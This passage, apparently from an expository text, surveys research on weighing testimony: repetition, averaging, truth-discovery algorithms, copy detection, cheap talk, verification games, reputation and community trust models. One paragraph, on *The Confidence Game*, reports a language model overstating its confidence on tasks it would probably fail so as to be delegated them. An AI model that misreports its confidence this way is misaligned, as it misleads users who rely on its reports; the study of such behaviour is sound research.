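### Whether people discount repetition

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice the difference. They cite a study of blogs that deny climate change, more than 80% of which relied on one person who had done no relevant research. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles saying it would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article saying it wouldn't. A second group read the same mix, but the four positive articles all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side.

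On a scale from 0 to 100, the group that read about four different experts was 15 points more confident in the positive forecast than the third group, and the group that read about the same expert four times was 13 points more confident. Most people could pick the names out of a list afterwards, so they hadn't simply overlooked them.

Yousif and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. In one experiment they replaced the journalists with students who had no expertise, and in another they asked people to recall the sources before judging. Repetition still raised confidence by 11 points in both. In a fourth experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources would be more believable than articles citing the same one. Even among these people, citing one expert four times raised confidence by 14 points, and citing four different experts raised it by 20.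 The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the groups were small, so we can't rule out that people gave the repeated expert moderately less weight.

The result was different when the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Confidence rose by 23 points when four students each reported the bear, but by only 4 when four articles cited the same student, so people can discount repetition. One explanation is that witnesses to a bear have obviously each looked for themselves, whereas four economists may all be using the same government statistics. If readers think so, it makes sense for them to treat the economists as less independent.

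Later experiments support this explanation. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a study in which 365 people were more convinced by separate sources when it was clear that they were separate, but still gave some weight to repetition. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* had 78 Americans judge 60 real claims from mock social media posts, and found that most weren't sensitive to whether the people posting had used the same sources. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues report in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* that only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent agreement.

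Connor Desai and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used too few repetitions. They showed 132 people one post for and one against genetically modified crops, followed by nine more posts in favour, in three batches of three. Depending on the group, the posts cited either a new expert each time or the same one throughout. After the first batch, confidence had risen by similar amounts in both groups, but it then kept rising in the group that saw new experts and stayed level in the other. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave a similar pattern.

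So people do eventually stop counting copies, but only after counting the first few. Counting those few isn't always a mistake. In earlier studies, some participants explained that an expert whom many people cite must be especially credible, which is Lackey's point about Chad. This is a good reason only if the people who cite the expert have some ability to choose good experts.

### Averaging or picking the better source

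Many reports are numbers, such as a price or a distance, and the agent can average them. This often works surprisingly well, even when one source is better than the other. Suppose two judges make unbiased estimates. The better judge's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is s, and the worse judge's is k times as large. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The average of their estimates has a mean squared error of

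s²(1 + k² + 2ρk)/4

This is smaller than the better judge's own s² whenever

k < √(3 + ρ²) − ρ

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the limit is √3, or about 1.73. With typical errors of 10 and 17 kilometres, a ratio of 1.7, averaging two estimates of a distance is therefore slightly more accurate than relying on the better judge. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3, because the second estimate tends to be wrong in the same direction as the first.

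These limits assume that the agent knows which judge is better. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick included this in a 2009 model, which Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, describe. It is called PAR, after the three quantities that determine whether to average or choose:

- the probability of detecting which judge is better (P)
- the difference in ability (A)
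- how much of the judges' information is redundant because they share it (R)

Extending the calculation above shows how the three interact. If the agent picks the better judge only some of the time, the average squared error from choosing falls between those of the two judges. The table shows how many times larger the worse judge's typical error must be before choosing beats averaging.

| Chance of picking the better judge | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
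|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 3.32 | 1.65 |
| 70% | averaging always wins | averaging always wins |

Soll and Larrick likewise concluded that averaging estimates is usually better than choosing one, except where differences in ability are large and easy to see. But in their four experiments, people chose one estimate nearly half the time and averaged only about 20% of the time.

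In most of the remaining cases, people gave the two estimates unequal weights. Bednarik and Schultze show that this is the best policy for an agent that knows how accurate the judges are. If the errors are independent, each estimate's weight should be inversely proportional to its mean squared error. For example, if the mean squared error is 1 for an adviser's estimate and 3 for the agent's own, the adviser's should get 75% of the weight. The combined estimate then has a mean squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for either a simple average or the adviser's estimate alone.

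Weighting does worse than averaging if the agent badly misjudges the difference. Suppose the agent and the adviser are equally good, but the agent thinks its own mean squared error is a third of the adviser's. It will give itself 75% of the weight and reduce its squared error by only 37.5%, when a plain average would halve it. This is still better than choosing, which would mean ignoring the adviser. Weighting did better than choosing for most of the errors Bednarik and Schultze considered.

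Averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. In Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, an audience guessed how many Roman emperors there had been. The average guess was 19.5, but there were 134. Stafford thinks people went by the few emperors they could remember. Asking another 5,000 people with the same bias would not have corrected the average.

### Small groups of good judges

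With many judges, the agent can also average the estimates of only the best few. Albert Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) call this a select crowd. They ranked judges by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their recent estimates, and averaged the estimates of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, this was accurate across a wide range of conditions, whereas averaging everyone and relying on the single best judge each did badly in some. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports that they used data from a survey of professional economic forecasters, and quotes Soll saying that the method is meant for crowds of perhaps 30 to 100 people.

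Adding judges to a group of five helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each judge has a typical error of 10, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of five judges then has a typical error of 7.7, and the average of fifty has 7.1. Adding more judges can never bring it below 7.07. Five judges with a typical error of 9 would therefore do slightly better than fifty with a typical error of 10. If the errors were independent, the average of the fifty would have a typical error of only 1.4 and would easily beat that of the five. The case for a small group is strongest where judges share information and there is a good record to rank them by.

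### Learning reliability from agreement alone

Without any record, the agent can still learn something from which sources agree, as people already seem to do. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) ran six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain. Participants inferred that informants who agreed were more accurate and more competent, even when they knew nothing else about the informants. The inference was weaker when the informants had a systematic bias.

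The reasoning behind this is sound if the sources are independent. Suppose X, Y and Z answer many yes-or-no questions, each with its own fixed reliability. X and Y agree 74% of the time, X and Z 66%, and Y and Z 62%. Subtracting the rate of disagreement in each case leaves 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If we define a source's edge as twice its reliability minus 1, each of these figures is the product of two sources' edges. So

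(X's edge)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

X's edge is either 0.8 or −0.8, so X is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% or 20% for Y and 70% or 30% for Z. The agent can't tell which set of figures is correct, because reversing every source's reliability would leave the rates of agreement the same. To choose between the two sets, it has to assume that most of the sources are better than chance.

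In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. One of their examples used anaesthetists' judgements of how fit patients were for surgery. Computer scientists who compare conflicting databases or websites call the same kind of problem truth discovery.

Before using such a method, the agent should check that the sources actually disagree. *DataRecycle* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds tables of figures from web pages. In one example, two pages give Tesla's annual sales in Germany as 200,000 and 250,000 cars. The figures don't conflict if they refer to different years.

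Suppose, then, that four guidebooks from the same year disagree about which museums open on Mondays.

| Museum | Guide A | Guide B | Guide C | Guide D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | open | closed |
| 2 | closed | closed | open | closed |
| 3 | open | open | closed | open |
| 4 | closed | closed | closed | open |
| 5 | open | open | closed | closed |

A simple version of the Dawid–Skene procedure gives each guide a single reliability and works as follows:

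1. Start with the votes. The probability of each answer is the share of guides that give it. For museums 1 to 4, the majority answer gets 75%. For museum 5, "open" gets 50%.
2. Estimate each guide's reliability as the average probability of its answers. A and B get 0.70, and C and D get 0.50.
3. Use these reliabilities to work out each museum's probabilities again with Bayes' rule. For museum 5, A and B each contribute a ratio of 7/3 in favour of "open", and C and D contribute nothing. The odds are 5.4 to 1, so "open" rises to 84%.
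4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. In the second round, A and B rise to 0.84, C and D fall to 0.43, and "open" rises to 98%.

The procedure breaks the tie because A and B were in the majority at the other four museums. The full version keeps separate error rates for each true answer, so it can also handle sources like the mechanic who finds faults in most cars.

If the agent keeps going, A and B approach 100% and C and D approach 40%. Five museums are far too few to justify such confidence. An agent can moderate its confidence by adding imaginary right and wrong answers, as it would when counting a source's past successes.

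### Detecting copies

A more serious problem is that the procedure treats copies as independent support. Suppose guide C's publisher sells the same text under two other titles. The agent now has six guides, and C's answer ties or wins the vote at every museum. If the agent follows the same steps, C and its copies approach 100% only because they agree with one another. A and B fall to about 40%, and the agent concludes that museum 5 is closed.

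Agents can look for copying in the answers themselves. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava (2009) treat shared mistakes as much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and every question has one right answer and ten equally likely wrong ones. If the sources are independent, they will give the same wrong answer to only 0.4% of questions, but if one always copies the other, they will do so for 20%. A shared mistake therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of copying. A shared correct answer has a ratio of only 1.25, so about eighteen of them are needed to provide as much evidence as one shared mistake. Mapmakers have long used the same idea, adding invented streets to their maps to catch rivals who copy them.

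To use this test, the agent needs to know which answers are mistakes, but to find the mistakes it needs to know who is copying. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate both together, revising each in turn, much as Dawid and Skene do with answers and reliabilities. The test is weaker for yes-or-no questions, where a shared mistake has a ratio of only 5. The agent can also mistake independent sources for copiers when a mistake is common. For example, two people who both say there were about twenty Roman emperors probably haven't copied each other. This matters less than it seems for weighing their answers, because a shared misconception also makes agreement less informative.

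Another approach is to predict which sources will report alike and ask only a few of them. In *Strategies for Truth Discovery under Resource Constraints*, Etuk, Norman and colleagues (2015) simulated 100 sources of three types. Sources of the same type gave similar reports 80% of the time. The agent grouped sources by visible features, such as follower count, and learned how many to ask from each group. It was about as accurate as an agent that asked everyone, while asking fewer sources. However, it eventually found out the truth, so it wasn't learning only from whether sources agreed.

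### When most sources are bad

All methods that rely on agreement fail if most sources are wrong in the same way. If X, Y and Z are liars, an agent that assumes they are right more often than chance will become very confident in the opposite of the truth. Adding more sources won't help if they come from the same population.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017), Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant study what an agent can learn when a fraction α of its data is good and the rest could be anything, including data that an adversary may have designed to mislead. If α is below one half, no method can be sure of finding the right answer. Suppose 20% of reviewers in a city are honest, and the other 80% belong to four groups of 20% each, with each group promoting its own set of restaurants. All five groups are consistent, and the reviews alone don't show which one is honest.

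The agent can still narrow the possibilities down to five. Charikar and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of problems, an agent can find a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. They call this list-decodable learning. The length of the list depends on α, not on the amount of data, so the adversary can lengthen it by adding reviews only if this lowers the honest share. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart (2018) later showed how to make the best answer on the list more accurate when the good data follow a bell curve, though their method needs more data and computation.

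A small amount of verified data can then show which answer is right. A visitor who eats at a few restaurants on which the five groups disagree can usually rule out four of the groups. If every group's reviews are consistent and the visitor chooses well, three meals may be enough, since each can rule out about half of the remaining groups. For X, Y and Z, there are only two possibilities. Either they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, or they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. If the agent checks one question on which all three agreed and finds that they were right, the odds in favor of the first possibility rise from even to 84 to 1. Two groups that agree about nearly everything are harder to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

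*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2018) applies this to crowds of people who each answer several yes-or-no questions. It assumes that the agent knows the true answers to a small number of questions, which stays fixed however many there are in total. If honest people never make mistakes and each person answers r questions, the agent can work out nearly all the answers as long as more than 1 in 2^r people are honest. With three answers per person, just over one in eight is enough. Below that share, dishonest people could make every possible pattern of answers equally common, so the honest pattern would no longer stand out. The result requires an enormous number of people, so it mainly shows what is possible in principle.

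## Sources with motives of their own

The reviewers who promote their own restaurants mislead visitors because somebody gains when they are believed. A thermometer with a loose wire is also wrong, but its errors have nothing to do with who is reading it. A shop assistant who has grown fond of one brand favours it with every customer. An agent can measure how often the thermometer or the assistant is wrong and keep using those figures. But a swindler adapts his story to what each customer is likely to believe, so his error rate may change as soon as the agent starts to rely on it.

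### Advice against the source's lean

Suppose the assistant advises customers choosing between a blue and a green vacuum cleaner. He endorses blue 90% of the time when blue is better and 50% of the time when green is better, and otherwise endorses green. His endorsement of blue has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8, and raises a customer's belief that blue is better from 50% to 64%. His endorsement of green has a ratio of 0.5 to 0.1, or 5, and raises the customer's belief that green is better from 50% to 83%.

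As with the mechanic who finds faults in most cars, a report that goes against the source's bias deserves more weight, because the assistant has little reason to endorse green unless it is better. If each cleaner is the better one half the time, he is right 70% of the time overall. But a customer who gave every endorsement a 70% chance of being right would trust the blue ones too much and the green ones too little.

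### Working out what a speaker would say

Customers seldom know such percentages, but they may know that the assistant earns a commission on blue. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, show how a listener could use that knowledge. Their speaker expects the listener to take advice at face value, and values each choice the listener might make at

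λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker usually gives the advice that leads to the highest-value choice, but sometimes makes mistakes. The listener compares how likely the speaker would be to give this advice if it were good and if it were bad, then applies Bayes' rule.

A simplified version with two credit cards shows the effect. One card is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth nothing, but the listener doesn't know which is which. The speaker may get a bonus, also worth 1, if the listener signs up for card A. Suppose the speaker's log-odds of recommending A are four times the difference in value between the cards. The table shows how strongly the listener believes that the recommended card is better.

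| Speaker | Recommends A, no bonus | Recommends A, bonus on A | Recommends B, bonus on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 69% | 52% | 82% |
| Partner (λ = 0.8) | 96% | 92% | 98% |

The bonus makes the stranger's recommendation of A almost worthless as evidence, since the stranger would probably have recommended it anyway. Psychologists call this "explaining away". Oktar and colleagues compare it to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on, which makes rain less likely. The partner cares enough about the listener that the bonus hardly matters. If the listener thinks a speaker is purely selfish, the advice has no effect. Oktar and colleagues suggest that this may keep political opponents in disagreement even when they hear the same testimony.

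In a test of these predictions, 77 Americans imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommending a credit card. They rated the card after learning that the speaker would get no referral bonus, $10, $100 or $1,000. They rated it higher when the speaker was closer to them and lower when the bonus was larger, and the bonus mattered less with closer speakers. Ratings of the stranger's card fell below neutral, so people seem to have considered that the card might be bad.

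*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* fits the model to people's answers in two larger, preregistered experiments. In the first, 626 Americans each judged advice about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription, rating all sixteen combinations of four speakers and four incentives. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average ratings, at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicine. Correlations with individuals' ratings were lower, averaging 0.60.

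However, people could have produced much the same ratings with a simple rule of thumb, such as subtracting the speaker's incentive from the speaker's benevolence. This rule explained 31.9% of the variation in the answers, and the model explained 31.7%. The model better predicted how much less a bonus mattered when the speaker was benevolent, but the experiment couldn't really distinguish the model from the rule.

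The second experiment, with 555 people, could distinguish reasoning about motives from the rule of thumb because it changed the incentives so that whatever benefited the speaker also benefited the listener. The speaker and listener now split the referral bonus, houses with high commissions were selling at steep discounts, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. A listener who reasons about motives should now trust the speaker more as the incentive grows, whereas one who follows the rule of thumb should still trust the speaker less. People's trust rose with the incentive. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with average ratings in all three settings, while the correlations for the rule of thumb were negative, reaching −0.59 for credit cards.

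This is good evidence that people don't automatically discount what someone says because that person stands to gain. They might still be switching between two simple rules, one for shared interests and one for separate interests. The experiment also made the incentives unusually clear. The researchers explained how the rewards were linked and excluded 83 people who hadn't understood this. In a real shop, the customer often doesn't know that there is a commission. Researchers have since tried a similar test on language models.

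### When the source expects suspicion

The speaker in this model expects the listener to be naive. A real salesman knows that customers discount what he says, and can exaggerate to compensate. Economists study this situation with models of "cheap talk", in which a source can say anything without penalty and the listener can't verify it.

Suppose a builder knows how much a homeowner ought to spend on a roof. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, and the builder wants the homeowner to spend £100 more than that. If the homeowner believed exact figures, the builder would add £100 to each one. A homeowner who expected this would subtract £100, so the builder would add £200, and so on, until the homeowner could learn nothing from an exact figure.

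The homeowner can believe a vaguer report. Suppose the builder says "small job" if the roof needs less than £300 and "big job" if it needs more. The homeowner should then spend £150 on a small job and £650 on a big one, the middle of each range. If the roof needs exactly £300, the builder would like the homeowner to spend £400, which is £250 away from either amount, so he doesn't mind which description he gives. He prefers £150 if the roof needs less than £300 and £650 if it needs more, so he has no reason to lie. Assuming that both of them judge how bad an error is by its square, the report reduces the homeowner's typical error from £289 to £176.

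A builder who wanted only £50 extra could use three descriptions, with boundaries at about £133 and £467, and the typical error would fall to £126. If he wanted £250 extra or more, no description would be believable. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that in every equilibrium of a broad class of such models, the source in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone.) Under some further assumptions, the listener does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the source can reveal everything when the two sides' interests are identical, but talk is no better than babbling when they are directly opposed.

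Reasoning harder about such a source's motives won't give an agent the detail the source leaves out. The agent has to find another source, change the incentives, or check for itself.

### Why full trust undoes itself

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, models in which sources can withhold information but can't lie. Most real sources fall in between. They can lie, but lying has drawbacks for them, such as the risk that the listener will check.

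Suppose a source gains 1 from each undetected lie and loses 4 from each detected one. The listener loses 1 by checking a report and 20 by believing a lie. If the listener never checks, the source does best by lying every time, and the listener loses 20 on every report. If the listener always checks, the source never lies, and the listener loses 1 on every report without catching any lies. But if the listener then stops checking, the source will start lying again.

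The only stable arrangement is for both sides to be unpredictable. If the listener checks a share c of reports, the source expects a lie to bring

(1 − c) × 1 − c × 4 = 1 − 5c

The source expects to gain nothing by lying rather than telling the truth when c, the share of reports the listener checks, is 20%. If a share q of reports are lies, the listener expects to lose 20q per report by not checking and 1 by checking. These losses are equal when q is 5%. In equilibrium, then, the listener checks 20% of reports, and 5% of reports are lies.

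This source's reports are true 95% of the time only because of the checks, so a listener who saw that record and stopped checking would get fewer true reports. In the earlier example, a stranger told a traveller which platform to use, and the stranger's accuracy didn't depend on what the traveller did. Here it depends on the listener's trust policy, so the listener can't use a record collected under one policy to predict how honest the source would be under another.

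Oddly, each side's rate of lying or checking depends entirely on the other side's payoffs, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes for police and criminals. If the loss from getting caught rises from 4 to 9, the listener can halve its checks to 10% of reports, but 5% of reports will still be lies. If the loss stays at 4 and checking takes half the effort, lies fall to 2.5%, but the listener still checks 20% of reports.

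This leaves the listener no better off than if it checked every report, since it loses 1 per report on average whether it checks or not. If the listener could instead promise to check 21% of reports, and the source believed the promise, a lie would lose the source 0.05 on average. The source would then tell the truth, and the listener would lose only 0.21 per report on average. Heavier penalties would now help too, because if a caught lie lost the source 9, the listener could promise to check only 11% of reports. The promise is hard to keep, because once the source always tells the truth, every check seems pointless. An organization with a fixed auditing budget may find it easier to keep than a person who decides afresh each time.

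The same paper points out that the equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomize. Real people are more likely to get careless after a run of honest reports and careful again after a lie, so both rates could rise and fall. When there are several listeners, each also has an incentive to leave the checking to others. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), listeners decide at the same time whether to check, and others may hear the result. By its formula, a listener who would check half the time when alone would check only a third of the time when there is one other similar listener, if each automatically heard what the other found.

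### Telling the truth until it pays to lie

So far the source has treated each report separately, but a source that expects to report again also has a reputation to consider. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener who is unsure of a source's motives and can judge them only by what the source does. A dishonest source then has good reason to be accurate for a while, so that the listener will believe it later. It may eventually benefit from using that trust to lie about something important.

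Counting past successes does not protect an agent from advisers who are right about small matters and lie about the first large one. Suppose half the advisers in a market are like this, and the other half are honest and always right. An adviser answers twenty small questions correctly. An agent that starts from a flat prior and counts successes would estimate the adviser's reliability at 21/22, or about 95%. The record is good evidence of competence, but both kinds of adviser would have answered all twenty correctly, so the chance that this one is honest is still 50%, and so is the chance that its next answer, on a large matter, is true.

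A dishonest adviser has more reason to exploit trust when there is less left to lose. If being trusted earns the adviser 1 per round and ten rounds remain, a lie that ends the relationship loses the adviser about 10, so only a lie worth more than that is tempting. With one round left, the adviser has so little to lose that almost any lie is tempting. An adviser close to retirement therefore deserves more caution than the same adviser did a few years earlier, even with a longer record.

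In this example, the first lie gives the adviser away. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows that a dishonest source can do better when its information is imperfect, because the public can't tell its lies from honest mistakes. Suppose an honest stock tipster is right 80% of the time. A dishonest one with the same information, who reverses one tip in ten, is right 74% of the time. Each wrong tip multiplies the odds that the tipster is dishonest by only 1.3, and each correct tip lowers those odds slightly. An investor who began with even odds would need nearly 300 tips, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the tipster was dishonest.

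Concern for reputation can also distort what well-meaning sources report. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way of dealing with racism. Saying so would make a policy maker more likely to think the social scientist is racist and ignore their advice on other issues. An adviser who cares only about good policy may therefore lie so that the policy maker will listen to their later advice.

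To see how strong the pressure is, suppose an adviser is equally likely to be biased or honest. A biased adviser always says "yes", while an honest one reports a signal that is right 90% of the time. If the adviser says "yes" and turns out to be right, the probability that they are honest still falls from 50% to 47%, because a biased adviser was more likely to say "yes". If "yes" turns out to be wrong, the probability falls to 9%. Saying "no" proves that the adviser is honest, whether or not it is correct.

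This complicates the advice to give more weight to reports against a source's lean. That advice works with the shop assistant, who isn't thinking about his reputation. But once sources know that such reports earn trust, honest and dishonest sources alike have a reason to make them, so the reports become weaker evidence. Morris proves that if the honest adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. Reputation also makes biased advisers restrain themselves and helps the listener identify them. In Morris's model, these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm, so a listener may sometimes do better by promising not to hold today's advice against an adviser tomorrow.

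*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI agent that states how confident it is before a user decides whether to give it a task. The agent earns a fee for each task it gets, even if it fails. In the paper's two-round game, honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. A user who assumed the agent was honest would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. The user also learns nothing about tasks the agent doesn't get, so an agent that expects to fail can sometimes protect its reputation by reporting low confidence.

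Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks at which it would probably fail. They calculate that such reporting would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegating tasks. Most of that loss came from information missing from the reports, which even a user who fully understood the agent's motives couldn't recover.

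### Remedies, and what they cost honest newcomers

One remedy is for the agent to weight each correct report in a source's record by what the source could have gained by lying. If a lie would now earn the source £10,000, a single truthful report made when a lie would have earned that much is a good reason to trust it, while twenty made when a lie would have earned £1 are no reason. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they can't build a record on large matters until somebody trusts them with one.

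The agent can let new sources earn its trust by starting with small stakes, but it has to raise the stakes gradually. Suppose a dishonest source gains the amount at stake by lying, loses all trust afterwards, and gains nothing by telling the truth. Suppose also that the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each round anyway. If the agent offers a stake of 1 and then jumps to 100, the dishonest source will wait, because a 90% chance of gaining 100 is better than gaining 1 now. To prevent this, the stakes must grow by less than a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11% per round. The dishonest source will then lie in the first round, when the agent has little to lose. But an honest newcomer needs about 44 rounds to get from 1 to 100, and in that time handles only a fifth of the business that full trust would have brought.

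*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds a similar pattern when the party whose motives are in doubt is the one receiving information. In its example, a manufacturer tells a retailer about demand without knowing whether the retailer shares its interests. If the possible conflict of interest is large and the retailer's reputation is poor enough, the best arrangement for both is to start small and let the stakes grow. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes should be and the faster they should grow. The manufacturer benefits from communicating even with a biased retailer, so the gradual increase is meant to give that retailer a reason to keep behaving well rather than reveal its bias immediately.

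Penalties work faster, because they can make a lie unattractive from the first report. But the agent often can't tell a lie from a mistake. Suppose the listener in the checking game checked a fifth of reports and charged 4 for each error it found. An honest source that is wrong in 10% of its reports would lose 0.08 per report on average, and an honest newcomer who is still learning and is wrong 30% of the time would lose 0.24. Some honest newcomers will give up, and others will report only what they are sure of. A deposit that the source forfeits if it lies has the same problem, and also excludes people who can't afford one.

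The agent can also delay trust by recording a newcomer's reports for a while without acting on them. This deters a dishonest source only if the trial takes more work than the lie is worth. If each accurate report takes work worth 1, a trial of twenty reports will discourage someone who hopes to gain 15 from a lie, but not someone who hopes to gain 50. It will also discourage an honest newcomer who expects to earn less than 20 from the whole relationship. Delay therefore works best where honest sources can expect years of business and a single lie brings in little.

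## What happens when a whole community follows the same policy

In a community, everyone who learns from others is also a source for them. If one person believes a false report and repeats it, the mistake reaches other people as new evidence. What people believe also affects what they try, and so what they can report. It is sensible for one diner to avoid a restaurant with two bad reviews, but if the whole town avoids it and the reviewers were just unlucky, nobody will find out.

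### Trust when some members are unreliable

Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, simulated a town with a restaurant where exactly half the dishes are good and a new one where 50.1% are good. For all the townspeople know, the new restaurant's figure could be 49.9%. Each of the 64 townspeople starts with a random degree of belief that the new restaurant is better. At each step, those who think it probably is try 64 dishes there and tell everyone how many were good. A run ends when all the townspeople are more than 99% sure that the new restaurant is better, when all of them think it probably isn't, or after 20,000 steps. If they all think it probably isn't, nobody eats there again, so no new evidence can correct them. This happened in 11 of 500 runs even when every report was honest.

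Ball and colleagues then made some agents unreliable. These agents reported either noise, as if they had tossed a fair coin for each dish, or the reverse of what they had found. The others knew how many agents were unreliable but not which ones. Under one policy, they trusted every report fully. Under the other, they discounted every report by the share r of reliable members:

new belief = r × (belief if the report is true) + (1 − r) × (belief if the report is false)

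The table shows what percentage of the runs that settled on an answer reached the right one. With no unreliable members, 97.8% did.

| Reliable members | Unreliable members report | Full trust | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | noise | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| 50% | noise | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| 25% | noise | 70.0% | 96.9% |
| 75% | reversed results | 87.2% | 97.6% |
| 50% | reversed results | 39.8% | 98.4% |
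| 25% | reversed results | 1.8% | 93.8% |

Full trust works well when most people are honest and the rest are confused, because noise dilutes the evidence without favoring the wrong answer. Reversed results do more harm because they cancel honest ones. If only a quarter of members are reliable and the rest reverse their results, reversed reports outnumber honest ones three to one, and a trusting community almost always ends up with the wrong answer.

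It is easy to explain why full trust failed, but harder to explain why discounting did so well. With 25% reliable members, each agent hears about 16 honest reports and 47 reversed ones. Giving every report a quarter of its usual weight weakens both groups equally, so the reversed reports should still outweigh the honest ones. But the median successful run took 1,238 steps, about four times the 321 steps in a fully honest community. That is roughly what one would expect if the agents had learned only from the honest quarter, which they had no way of doing. The results for 50% and 75% fit the same pattern. The 93.8% result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

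Ball and colleagues conclude that discounting is more accurate but usually slower. Their figures only partly support the claim about speed. With 25% reliable members and noise, the median successful run took 1,315 steps with discounting and 847 with full trust. With half the members reversing their results, discounting was faster, taking 633 steps compared with 1,118 for full trust. In the worst environment, full trust took 459 steps and discounting took 1,238, but only nine of the 500 runs with full trust succeeded, probably because of a lucky start.

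The agents were also told exactly how many members were unreliable, which real communities don't know. Even the correct share may not help much if the unreliable members are influential. Ball and colleagues took a network based on the emails of 1,005 people at a research institution and made the ten members who wrote to the most people report reversed results. A trusting community then typically took 60% longer to reach an average belief of 0.7 in the truth. Agents who discounted reports by the overall share of unreliable members would hardly have discounted them, since these ten were only 1% of the community.

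### Asking a neighbour or asking an expert

Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, compared rules for believing others in a community of specialists. Each scientist gathers data on one question and eventually gets it right. On every other question, scientists have to rely on what their neighbours in the network believe. Mayo-Wilson tested three ways of choosing whom to believe:

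- any neighbour, at random
- an expert neighbour if there is one, and otherwise any neighbour
- the neighbour with the fewest links between them and an expert

Each rule also had a version in which the scientist followed the majority of the eligible neighbours instead of picking one.

If nobody ever misunderstands anybody, even believing a random neighbour eventually gives everyone the right answers. The experts stop changing their minds once they have found the truth, and the truth spreads outwards from them. But following the majority of all one's neighbours can fail. Suppose five friends share a false belief, and each also knows one outsider who has the right answer. Each friend hears four wrong answers and one right one, so none of them ever changes their mind. Following the majority of expert neighbours can fail in the same way, because scientists without expert neighbours follow the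 majority of all their neighbours instead.

In about 4,500 simulated networks, the rules that reached the truth took about the same time, except that believing a random neighbour was slower on the easiest problems. On hard problems, the choice of rule hardly mattered because making the discovery took much longer than spreading it.

Misunderstandings change this. If listeners mishear one answer in ten, someone who asks an expert gets the wrong answer 10% of the time, rising to 18% two steps from the expert and 24% three steps away. Believing a random neighbour therefore produced the most errors, and following the majority of the neighbours closest to an expert produced the fewest. When scientists in a network mostly talked to others in their own field, they made discoveries faster because they shared more data, but they passed those discoveries on to outsiders less accurately.

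Credulous groups can therefore do well if their experts are honest and messages rarely get garbled. Kevin Zollman makes a stronger case for them in *Modeling the social consequences of testimonial norms* (2015). In many of his simulations, agents that believed others without judging them did better than agents that tried to find reliable informants. The selective agents tended to form cliques, some with mostly true beliefs and others with mostly false ones. How well selecting sources works depends on the standard an agent uses, and an agent with false beliefs may select people who share those beliefs.

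### Trusting people who agree with you

Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall examined that danger in *Scientific polarization* (2018). Their agents choose between two options, much as the townspeople do, and everyone reports honestly. But they give less weight to evidence from people whose beliefs differ from their own. As Ball and colleagues describe the rule, an agent treats a reported result as true with probability

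1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

Here d is the difference between the two people's degrees of belief, p is how likely the agent thought the result was before hearing about it, and m sets how quickly trust falls as disagreement grows. When d × m reaches 1, the formula gives p, so the report doesn't change the agent's belief.

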